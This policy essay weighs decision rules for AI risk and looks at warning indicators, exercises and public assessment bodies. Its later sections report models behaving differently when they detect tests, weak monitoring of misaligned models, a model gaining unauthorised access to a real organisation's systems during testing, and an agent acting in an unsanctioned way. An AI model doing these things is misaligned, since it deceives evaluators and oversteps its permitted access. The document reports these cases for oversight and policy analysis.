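Suppose a government can wait, harden infrastructure with measures such as manual controls, or restrict access to the most capable AI models. This table shows invented figures for the total loss in billions of dollars, including the cost of the policy.

| Policy | Slow AI progress | Continued progress | Very fast progress | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
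|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Harden infrastructure | 10 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Restrict frontier models | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Wald (1950) proposed minimising the worst possible loss in *Statistical Decision Functions*. Under this rule, the government should restrict models, because the loss from restriction never exceeds 30. The rule needs no probabilities, but it ignores how much a policy wastes in the milder futures.

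Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, instead compares each policy with the best one for the same future:

*regret = loss under the chosen policy − loss under the best policy for that future*

If AI progress is very fast, waiting leads to a loss of 100 when restriction would have led to a loss of 30, so the regret from waiting is 70. The greatest regret from hardening is 20, in the very fast future, and the greatest regret from restriction is 30, in the slow future. To minimise the greatest regret, the government should therefore harden infrastructure.

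Savage thought Wald's version, which minimises the worst possible loss, was untenable because it can make evidence worthless. In his example, someone must decide whether to replace a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit, while keeping the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 if it isn't. Someone following Wald's rule will replace the ladder however many tests it passes, because fallible tests can't rule out a defect. A minister following the same rule would restrict AI models whatever the evidence on AI progress.

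The regret rule is sensitive to the figures. If hardening left a loss of 70 in the very fast future instead of 50, its greatest regret would be 40, and the rule would favour restriction too. The choice switches at a loss of 60. An analyst who cannot say how likely very fast progress is may still be able to find out whether manual controls would keep the loss below 60.

The rule's choice can also depend on an option that nobody wants. Suppose an official adds a complete ban on advanced AI, with losses of 60, 60 and 5. The ban's greatest regret is 60, so the rule rejects it. But the lowest possible loss in the very fast future is now 5, which raises hardening's greatest regret to 45 while restriction's stays at 30, so the government switches to restriction because of a ban it has rejected. Savage, who credits the objection to Herman Chernoff, compares this to a shopper who chooses duck over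 chicken after hearing that the butcher also has goose. He considered the rule a rule of thumb at best, and in a preface dated 1971 he called such rules ill-founded. Even an office that lists options without ranking them, as the GAO does, could tilt the choice by including an extreme one.

### Testing a policy against many futures

Lempert and colleagues base robust decision making on regret, but they use it to find a policy's weaknesses instead of choosing a policy by a single formula. A policy is robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the values of everyone with a stake in the decision. Analysts first list the possible policies, the uncertainties outside the government's control, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches for those in which a favoured policy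 does badly. People then revise the policy and search again.

An analyst can do this by hand with the small table. Hardening has the smallest maximum regret as long as its loss in the very fast future stays below 60. But if restriction's loss were below 25 in every future, it would do better than hardening even if hardening's loss in the very fast future were 50. The experts could therefore study those two losses instead of arguing about when very fast progress might begin.

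Rough probabilities can still help. Waiting has the lowest expected loss only if slow progress is more than two-thirds likely, which is hard to believe after the advances of 2026.

A search can cover only the futures somebody thought to include. Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include even some that may turn out to be impossible, because leaving out an important one does more harm. Analysts who do this are less likely to miss an important event, but they still can. Lempert and colleagues also acknowledge that robustness suits people who worry about large losses. An entrepreneur who would risk everything for great wealth needs a different criterion.

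### Three views of AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts views on where AI is heading into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks today's systems are overhyped and worries about fraud, wasted investment and premature use. The "normal technology" camp expects AI to matter the way electricity did, as fallible institutions adopt it over decades. The "autonomous power" camp thinks AI may soon act on its own and escape control.

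These camps also disagree about who or what the main actor is, so they do not correspond exactly to slow, continued and very fast progress. Someone in the normal-technology camp can accept that AI skills are improving very fast and still expect companies to adopt AI slowly. The mirage camp's belief that AI's general ability is an illusion has become hard to defend now that AI models can complete long simulated cyber-attacks and out-argue champion debaters, but the camp's warnings about fraud and premature use do not depend on that belief.

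The Federation of American Scientists thinks several camps could support better testing, more openness about what models can do, and more technical staff in government. These measures mainly produce information, so a government would still have to decide whether to harden infrastructure or restrict models.

Savage's version of the regret rule for groups offers a compromise by selecting the policy under which no member expects a large regret. If each camp were certain of a different column in the table, the group would choose hardening. But Savage points out that the rule gives a view held by two people as much weight as one held by two hundred, and that members can gain by lying about their opinions.

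### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who oppose basing policy on extinction forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, set out a well-known case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Emergency planners often follow a similar approach, called all-hazards planning, in which they prepare for a consequence such as a loss of power, whatever its cause. Combined, the argument is:

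1. Nobody can tell which danger from AI will arrive first, or when.
2. Many of the dangers would have the same few consequences, such as the loss of power, water or communications.
3. Preparations for those consequences work whatever the cause, and remain useful if AI progress stalls.
4. Restrictions on a model lose their effect once someone releases or steals an equally capable one, and until then they concentrate power in a few companies.

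A government should therefore put resilience first.

The main weakness of this argument is that people cannot recover from every harm. Generators and manual valves are little use after a nuclear exchange, and a region cannot borrow repair crews if every other region needs them on the same day. Critics think hardening leaves a loss of 70, not 50, in the table's very fast future. The Federation of American Scientists supports resilience but says it should not excuse a failure to prevent risks earlier.

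Supporters can reply that resilience includes safeguards close to the harm, such as checking a report before a leader gives an irreversible order. Those checks also work against a crude forgery made without AI, which restricting models would not prevent. This argument is persuasive for cyber-attacks on water and power, since downloadable models caught up with a restricted one in about seven months. It is much weaker for an AI system that people cannot switch off, because recovery depends on people being in control.

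### The case for precaution

Supporters of precaution argue that governments should restrict dangerous AI capabilities before anyone has proved that they will cause harm. Their reasons are that some harm could be permanent, that proof may come too late to prevent it, and that a government can lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot undo a catastrophe. Members of the autonomous-power camp may think even a low chance of extinction justifies such restrictions.

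Precaution can support opposite policies. Restricting access to a model to keep it from attackers may also keep it from software makers who would use it to fix flaws. According to the Federation of American Scientists, "better safe than sorry" thinking in a military crisis can lead officials to take steps that make escalation more likely. A restriction on access may also be harder to lift than its supporters assume, because companies that already have access benefit from the restriction.

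Supporters can answer by limiting precaution to temporary measures that leave defenders with access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This is a good defence of staged releases and rules that expire. It does not justify an indefinite restriction against a harm nobody can describe, because critics can just as easily imagine an unspecified harm from the restriction.

### Plans with a built-in trigger

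Governments can combine resilience and precaution, for example by hardening infrastructure now and restricting models if the danger grows. Lempert and colleagues found in their study of sustainable development that no fixed strategy was robust, so they turned to strategies that adapt. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) suggest a "safety valve" for climate policy that ensures emissions fall but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive.

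A warning indicator is a measurable sign, chosen in advance, that a given future is approaching or that a policy should change. Suppose the government from the table checks an indicator before it acts. It restricts models if the alarm sounds and hardens infrastructure if it does not. The alarm sounds in 80 per cent of very fast futures and, falsely, in 20 per cent of the others. The average losses are:

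*slow progress: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14*

*continued progress: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22*

*very fast progress: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34*

The plan's greatest regret is 14, compared with 20 for hardening alone. Calculating these regrets doesn't require agreement on the probability of very fast progress, but it does require an estimate of how often the alarm will be wrong. The ladder problem recurs under the worst-loss rule, which would still have the government restrict models at once because the worst loss from doing so is 30, compared with 34 for the plan.

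False alarms can cancel the benefit. If the alarm sounded in more than half of slow futures, the plan's greatest regret would exceed 20, and the government would do better to harden infrastructure without waiting for a signal. Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore the warnings. If very fast progress has a 10 per cent chance, about 69 per cent of this indicator's alarms will be false even at the original error rates.

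An alarm that comes too late can do even more harm. Suppose dangerous models have already spread by the time the government restricts them, so the loss is 60 instead of 30. The average loss in the very fast future is then 58 and the regret is 28, which is worse than for hardening alone.

The threshold therefore has to allow for the time the response takes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete grows almost sixfold a year. At that rate, if a restriction takes a year to introduce and should be in force when models can complete 24-hour tasks, officials have to start when models can complete tasks of about four hours.

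Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive so they can put off a hard choice. A promise to "keep the evidence under review" makes this easy because it specifies no threshold, date or responsible official.

### Choosing the indicators

A useful indicator is measurable, early, hard to game and tied to a decision. The thresholds in these examples are invented.

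| Harm | Indicator | Decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Share of people in a yearly experiment who reject a genuine emergency warning | Above 20%, fund another channel, such as sirens or visits to homes | People may act differently in a real emergency |
| Cyber-attack | Success rate of the best downloadable model against defended test networks | Above 30%, utilities disconnect their control systems from the internet within 60 days | Developers can train models on known tests |
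| Infrastructure failure | Share of sites that staff can restore by hand before reserves run out | Below 90%, operators stop giving AI more control | Staff may prepare if they learn the date of the drill |

CFG, a European think tank, gives measurable definitions of the AI developments in its scenarios. It counts safeguards as adequate only if they prevent misuse that would kill more than a million people, do more than $100 billion of damage or change an election outcome by more than 3 per cent. These thresholds help to define a scenario but would make poor warning signs, because the deaths and damage would come too late and nobody can observe how the same election would have gone without AI.

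Another of CFG's definitions concerns the public release of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Such a release could come before any harm, but the threshold is easy to avoid. The persuasion experiments showed that special training can make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one, so a dangerous model might never reach the threshold.

Earlier signs tend to be less specific. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine that were neither too early nor too late in the chain of causes. It dropped both chip supply and job losses. Chip supply could give early notice of faster AI progress but wouldn't help a water company decide what to fix. Job losses are a more specific sign but appear after AI has changed the economy. A government probably needs at least one early, general indicator and one later, specific indicator for each harm.

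The Federation of American Scientists recommends tracking the share of AI research that AI does, because faster research could leave less time to respond to every other warning sign. It also notes that some models behave differently when they detect a test, so a low score does not always mean low risk. Results from physical drills are harder for an AI developer to influence than test scores.

The federation warns of "dashboard theater", in which officials collect indicators without acting on them. To avoid this, a government could make an official responsible for each indicator and set a deadline and budget for the response in advance.

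### What incident databases miss

Records of past incidents are an incomplete source of warnings. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, so they tend to miss failures that companies keep private and attacks whose victims never learn that AI played a part. They also leave out most near misses, such as a bad command to a pump that an operator cancels in time. Gradual harms, such as the loss of manual skills, may never produce an incident to record.

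Changes in the count can mislead too. Suppose a database lists 100 incidents one year and 200 the next. The true number may have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, with 10% reported each year. Or it may have stayed at 1,000 while a new reporting law raised the share reported from 10% to 20%. To tell the difference, analysts need a regular survey of a random sample of organisations, including those that have reported nothing.

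*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggests ways for the US government to learn of dangers before they become incidents. Officials would regularly interview employees of AI companies, staff a hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and place inspectors inside companies, as nuclear regulators do. These methods could uncover near misses at AI developers but not at a small water company that buys its software, so infrastructure operators would need their own confidential reporting channel.

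### Testing the plan in an exercise

A plan with a good indicator can still fail if the warning does not reach someone with the authority to act. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which employees of an AI company fear that its new system threatens national security but do not know whom in government to tell. The researchers recommend written response plans, triggers that activate them, and regular drills.

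Their scenarios cover an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model, and a user who gets around safeguards to develop a biological weapon. None starts with false information or a failure at an infrastructure company, so anyone assessing those harms would have to write new ones. For example, an exercise could begin with locked pump controllers and twelve hours of water left in the reservoir. After two hours, the organisers would send out a forged message from the mayor saying the water is poisoned. Participants would have to find crews, restore the supply and persuade residents to trust the real announcements.

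A discussion around a table is cheap and can show that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, but some exercises have to take place at the pumping station to find faults such as a seized valve. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends wargames, in which teams react to one another's moves, because escalation often arises from misunderstandings under pressure. An exercise is easier than a real emergency if the participants know it is coming or the organisers choose only problems the plan can solve. Outsiders should therefore write some of the scenarios and keep the details secret.

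Exercises should also include false alarms. In 2018, Hawaii's officials took 38 minutes to correct their mistaken missile warning. A team that has practised cancelling a warning can use a more sensitive trigger, because each false alarm will do less harm.

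## Which public bodies can carry out the assessment

Chaudhari wanted the GAO to produce the scenarios, causal models and warning indicators that a government would use. The usual argument for a technology assessment body is that it is independent, since it neither sells nor promotes AI, that rival parties trust it, and that it sets out options without choosing between them. Leaving the choice to others suits a decision that depends on how much people are willing to give up for safety. But the argument also assumes that the body can get the information it needs while that information is still current.

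### Independence and trust

The GAO and TAB are well protected against influence from AI companies, but less so against the legislators who fund them. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 with a governing board split equally between Republicans and Democrats. In 1995 a new Republican majority, which was cutting Congress's own budget, ended the office's funding, and it closed that September. Equal control by both parties did not protect it, because even if the members who oversee an office trust it, the whole legislature votes on its budget.

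The GAO would be harder to close because Congress relies on it for audits, though Congress could still shrink its science team. Making up for the loss of the old office took a long time. According to the GAO, the National Academy of Public Administration examined six kinds of scientific support for Congress in 2019 and found gaps in four. The academy recommended strengthening the existing offices and adding an advisory office rather than creating a new agency. The GAO, judging its own work, now considers the gaps substantially closed.

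Trust also depends on the subject. Both American parties want clean water, so an office should lose little support by studying attacks on water companies. Studying misinformation is riskier, because the parties disagree about which claims are false. An assessor who wrote about false claims of election fraud would offend some of the people who vote on the assessor's budget. The assessor would be tempted to write about deepfake technology and leave out politicians' behaviour, even though the 2020 and 2026 elections suggest that the behaviour matters more.

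### What these bodies have done since 2022

The GAO has covered all three harms since Chaudhari's post, but separately. It audited the federal assessments of AI in critical infrastructure. In a short note on deepfakes, it warned that detection tools have limited effect in practice and that disinformation may keep spreading after someone identifies a video as fake.

The GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (December 2025) covers people who get generative AI systems to produce harmful content, disclose sensitive information or carry out malicious instructions. The GAO concluded that no current system is immune to such misuse and that developers have more incentive to improve performance than to prevent it. The closest the note comes to measuring how much AI helps attackers is an academic estimate that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing attacks by more than 95 per cent. The note ends with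 questions for policymakers instead of policy options, and it does not estimate how likely the risks are. Leaving out likelihoods is excusable in a short note, but the GAO had criticised federal agencies for the same omission a year earlier.

In May 2026 the GAO began a study much closer to Chaudhari's subject. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment* has four questions:

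1. How has AI affected what attackers can do?
2. How do defenders use AI, and how does it help them?
3. What difficulties do defenders have in using it?
4. What policy options, if any, could help?

To answer the first question, the team could estimate uplift by comparing attackers who have AI with similar attackers who don't. None of the questions covers the effects of a successful attack, such as how long a city would be without water.

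The same month, the GAO published a framework for judging how well the United States competes with other countries in AI. It groups the relevant factors under science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. Analysts choose an outcome, pick indicators, analyse the data and develop policy options. The framework's summary mentions only two risks of AI, lost jobs and higher energy use. A framework for competitiveness need not cover catastrophes, but the procedure would work just as well if analysts replaced an outcome such as "influence over global technology standards" with an uninterrupted supply of drinking water.

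Austria's parliament had a paper on catastrophic AI risk before Chaudhari wrote his post. Arge ITA-AIT Parlament's *Existenzielle Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018) ("Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence") is two pages long, and its publishers updated it in November 2022. The researchers asked what AI systems would be able to do in a few years, what goals they would pursue and how this would affect people and society. They thought AI's development was largely unpredictable and offered no likelihoods, scenarios or policy options. Even after the update, their examples of progress were computers that won at chess, Go, poker and television quizzes.

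*Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* ("Foresight and Technology Assessment"; Fischer, Frey and colleagues, 2026) describes how Austrian researchers now regularly search journals and other published sources for new topics, then select those relevant to Austria and to parliament's agenda for the next 6 to 18 months. They cannot afford to gather their own data. The May 2026 edition has six new topics, including dementia and quantum sensors, and the only one about AI concerns jobs. A disaster that has never happened is unlikely to be on a parliamentary agenda. The researchers also look for problems that other institutions have missed, but such a problem still has to be chosen as one of the six topics.

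In 2024 and 2025, Germany's TAB published 18 short profiles of new developments identified through horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. It also completed the study of cybersecurity in the food supply and a study of deepfakes, which examines gaps in the law and possible responses by government and civil society. The Bundestag has since ordered a study of AI in decentralised power systems. Because these three projects cover false media, cyber-attacks and infrastructure separately, an analyst working on any one of them could easily miss combined effects, such as those of a forged message circulating during a power cut.

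The best available list contains no study that covers all three harms together. Fischer and colleagues searched the database of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, whose 24 members include bodies outside Europe, and found 67 studies published between November 2025 and April 2026. The topics include deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and elections, and digitalisation and security, and one Norwegian study is called *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights*. The list covers only six months and gives topics rather than contents, so an older or less obviously titled study may exist, but there is no sign that any parliament has received the study Chaudhari asked for.

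### What a company leaves out

An assessor who relies on published evidence sees only what AI developers choose to publish. METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 show that access to unpublished evidence can change an assessor's view. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the company's internal report to examine its claim that misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards were good. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

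This can happen without any false statement. In a hypothetical case, a company publishes ten tests in which its monitoring caught nine of ten dangerous actions, and withholds ten others in which it caught four of ten. The public sees a success rate of 90 per cent, but a reviewer with all 20 results would calculate 65 per cent.

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover incidents. In August 2026, Anthropic was collecting records of its security tests to give to METR when it found a set that its own earlier search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that checking these records revealed a fourth case in which one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test.

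Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The results came out three weeks later. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers, which made the results harder for outsiders to check. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reports that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but that those models may already have passed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

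In October, by contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers based their work on a single report. A legislator has to choose between a review that outsiders can check more fully and one whose reviewers saw more. A public assessor should accept some secrecy in exchange for access, provided it can always describe publicly what it had to leave out and say whether its conclusions depend on the omitted material.

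METR is a nonprofit, and its access depends on agreements with the company. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review but did not use it. A public body would be in much the same position unless legislators gave it stronger powers. The GAO has a legal right to most records held by federal agencies, but no general right to those of private companies.

### What a government leaves out

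Governments withhold information too. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump called for a voluntary framework under which AI developers would let the government examine advanced models before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the framework was expected to allow access up to 30 days before release. In August the White House told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worry other companies will not volunteer for reviews they know little about.

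The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, on grounds that included national security and commercial confidentiality. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the 30 records total 60 pages, seven of which are the framework. Most of the rest are messages about which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

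The government has a fair case for hiding the list of partners, since the list would tell attackers whose computers to break into. The case for withholding the entire seven-page framework is weaker. Without the framework, an outside assessor cannot tell which models the government examines, what it tests them for or what happens if one fails. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework excludes open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open model, so the government may be reviewing only some of the models that matter.

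### How long an assessment takes

The GAO can advise a member of Congress within 24 hours and write a two-page note in three months. A full technology assessment takes much longer. The office's own counts give a rough idea of how long. It issued six assessments in 2024 and had seven or nine under way in early 2025, depending on which of its two figures is right. If the flow of work is steady,

*average length = number under way ÷ number finished per year*

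*7 ÷ 6 = 1.2 years, or about 14 months*

*9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 years, or 18 months*

This probably overstates the length a little, because the team was growing and some projects had only just begun. The GAO has also started producing shorter assessments on subjects such as generative AI. It expects to finish the one on AI and cybersecurity in 2026, so that one would take eight months at most.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continues, the length of these tasks would grow as follows during an assessment.

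| Product | Time to produce | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page note | 3 months | 1.6 times |
| Assessment of AI and cybersecurity | Up to 8 months | Up to 3.3 times |
| Typical full assessment | 14 to 18 months | 8 to 14 times |

Since starting work in May, the cybersecurity team has had to cope with the arrival of Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and with news of weaknesses in internet encryption.

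However, some parts of an assessment go out of date faster than others. The number of pumping stations with working manual valves changes slowly, and so does the law on who may order an evacuation. A team could spend a year on those subjects and its findings would still be mostly current. What AI models can do changes faster, so the team should write that chapter last or get it from someone who tests the models every month.

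### The other candidates

AISI is best placed to write that chapter. It has tested both of Anthropic's Mythos models and published results on Kimi K3.1 Pro within weeks of the model's release. It is also willing to report its own difficulties, and published a report when an AI agent behaved in an unsanctioned way during its tests of Mythos 5. But AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for promoting AI.

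The same department keeps the register of AI risks that Jarvis described to parliament. He said it covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", from national security and defence to the economy and society. By that description, it comes closer than anything else that exists to an assessment of all three harms, but he didn't give any of its scores.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order. CAISI still published its results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the pause either was brief or did not cover foreign models. A government that published only the weaknesses of foreign models would give its own legislators a distorted picture of the risk.

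International panels are harder for any single government to silence. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the published science for governments, and its second edition appeared in 2026. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report every year. Both summarise evidence and leave policy to governments, and neither can inspect a particular country's power stations.

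*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) shows that such work can be quick. Casper, Mindermann and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from competing American and Chinese companies, published it two months after a conference in May. They present it as a complement to Bengio's report. They called for better tests of uplift, shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, and more research on how society can withstand failures. They could agree partly because they covered only research priorities. The same people would have found it much harder to agree on a ranking of countries' defences or companies' safeguards.

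| Body | Access to unreleased models | Secret intelligence | Speed | Openness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO or TAB | No right to it | Some for the GAO, probably little for TAB | Months to over a year | High | High, though legislators control the budget |
| AISI | By agreement with developers | Possible through other agencies | Weeks | Fairly high | Part of a ministry |
| UK register of AI risks | Possible through AISI | Possible | Unclear | Low | Run by a ministry |
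| CAISI | By agreement with developers | Possible through other agencies | Weeks | Depends on the White House | Part of a ministry |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published evidence | None | About a year | High | No single government controls it |
| UN scientific panel | Mostly published evidence | None | A year | High | No single government controls it |

The bodies with the best access to models and intelligence all have close ties to a government, while the more independent ones rely mainly on what others publish. A new institution might have the same problem, because companies and intelligence agencies share secrets with people they expect to keep them.

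### Ways to divide the work

A testing institute such as AISI could lead. It already has the models, the technical staff and a working relationship with the developers, and it could revise its findings after every important release. This makes most sense if a government mainly wants to know whether to restrict a model. The institute would be poorly suited to studying the other links in the chain, because a test on a simulated network cannot show how many water companies have laid off their engineers. Ministers could also stop publication, as the American example shows.

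Alternatively, an international panel could assess the AI models once for all countries, and each country could study its own infrastructure, elections and emergency services. Small countries would benefit most. Austria's researchers already offer to summarize and adapt foreign studies for parliament, which costs far less than repeating the research. But a yearly report on models would often be out of date, and the panel could publish only what many governments and companies were willing to share.

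A technology assessment body could also take responsibility for the whole study and rely on others for much of the evidence. For the water question, AISI or CAISI would report how often the best downloadable models break into defended test networks. The water regulator would provide the results of drills in which staff restore the water supply by hand. Intelligence agencies would say which states and groups seem interested in such an attack, if necessary in a secret annex that only a few legislators could read. The assessment body would combine this evidence, look for cases in which one harm worsens another, and list the options.

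This last arrangement is the most promising for a study of all three harms, because it makes somebody responsible for studying how they are connected. It is also the easiest to obstruct, since any contributor can send its material late or not at all. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring the testing institute and the regulators to contribute by a fixed date, and by letting the assessment body publicly name any that miss it.

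The body would also need to keep its report current. After a full study, it could publish a short update every three months, which is about how long the GAO takes to write a two-page note. The updates would replace the old test results but not change the chapters on subjects that develop more slowly.
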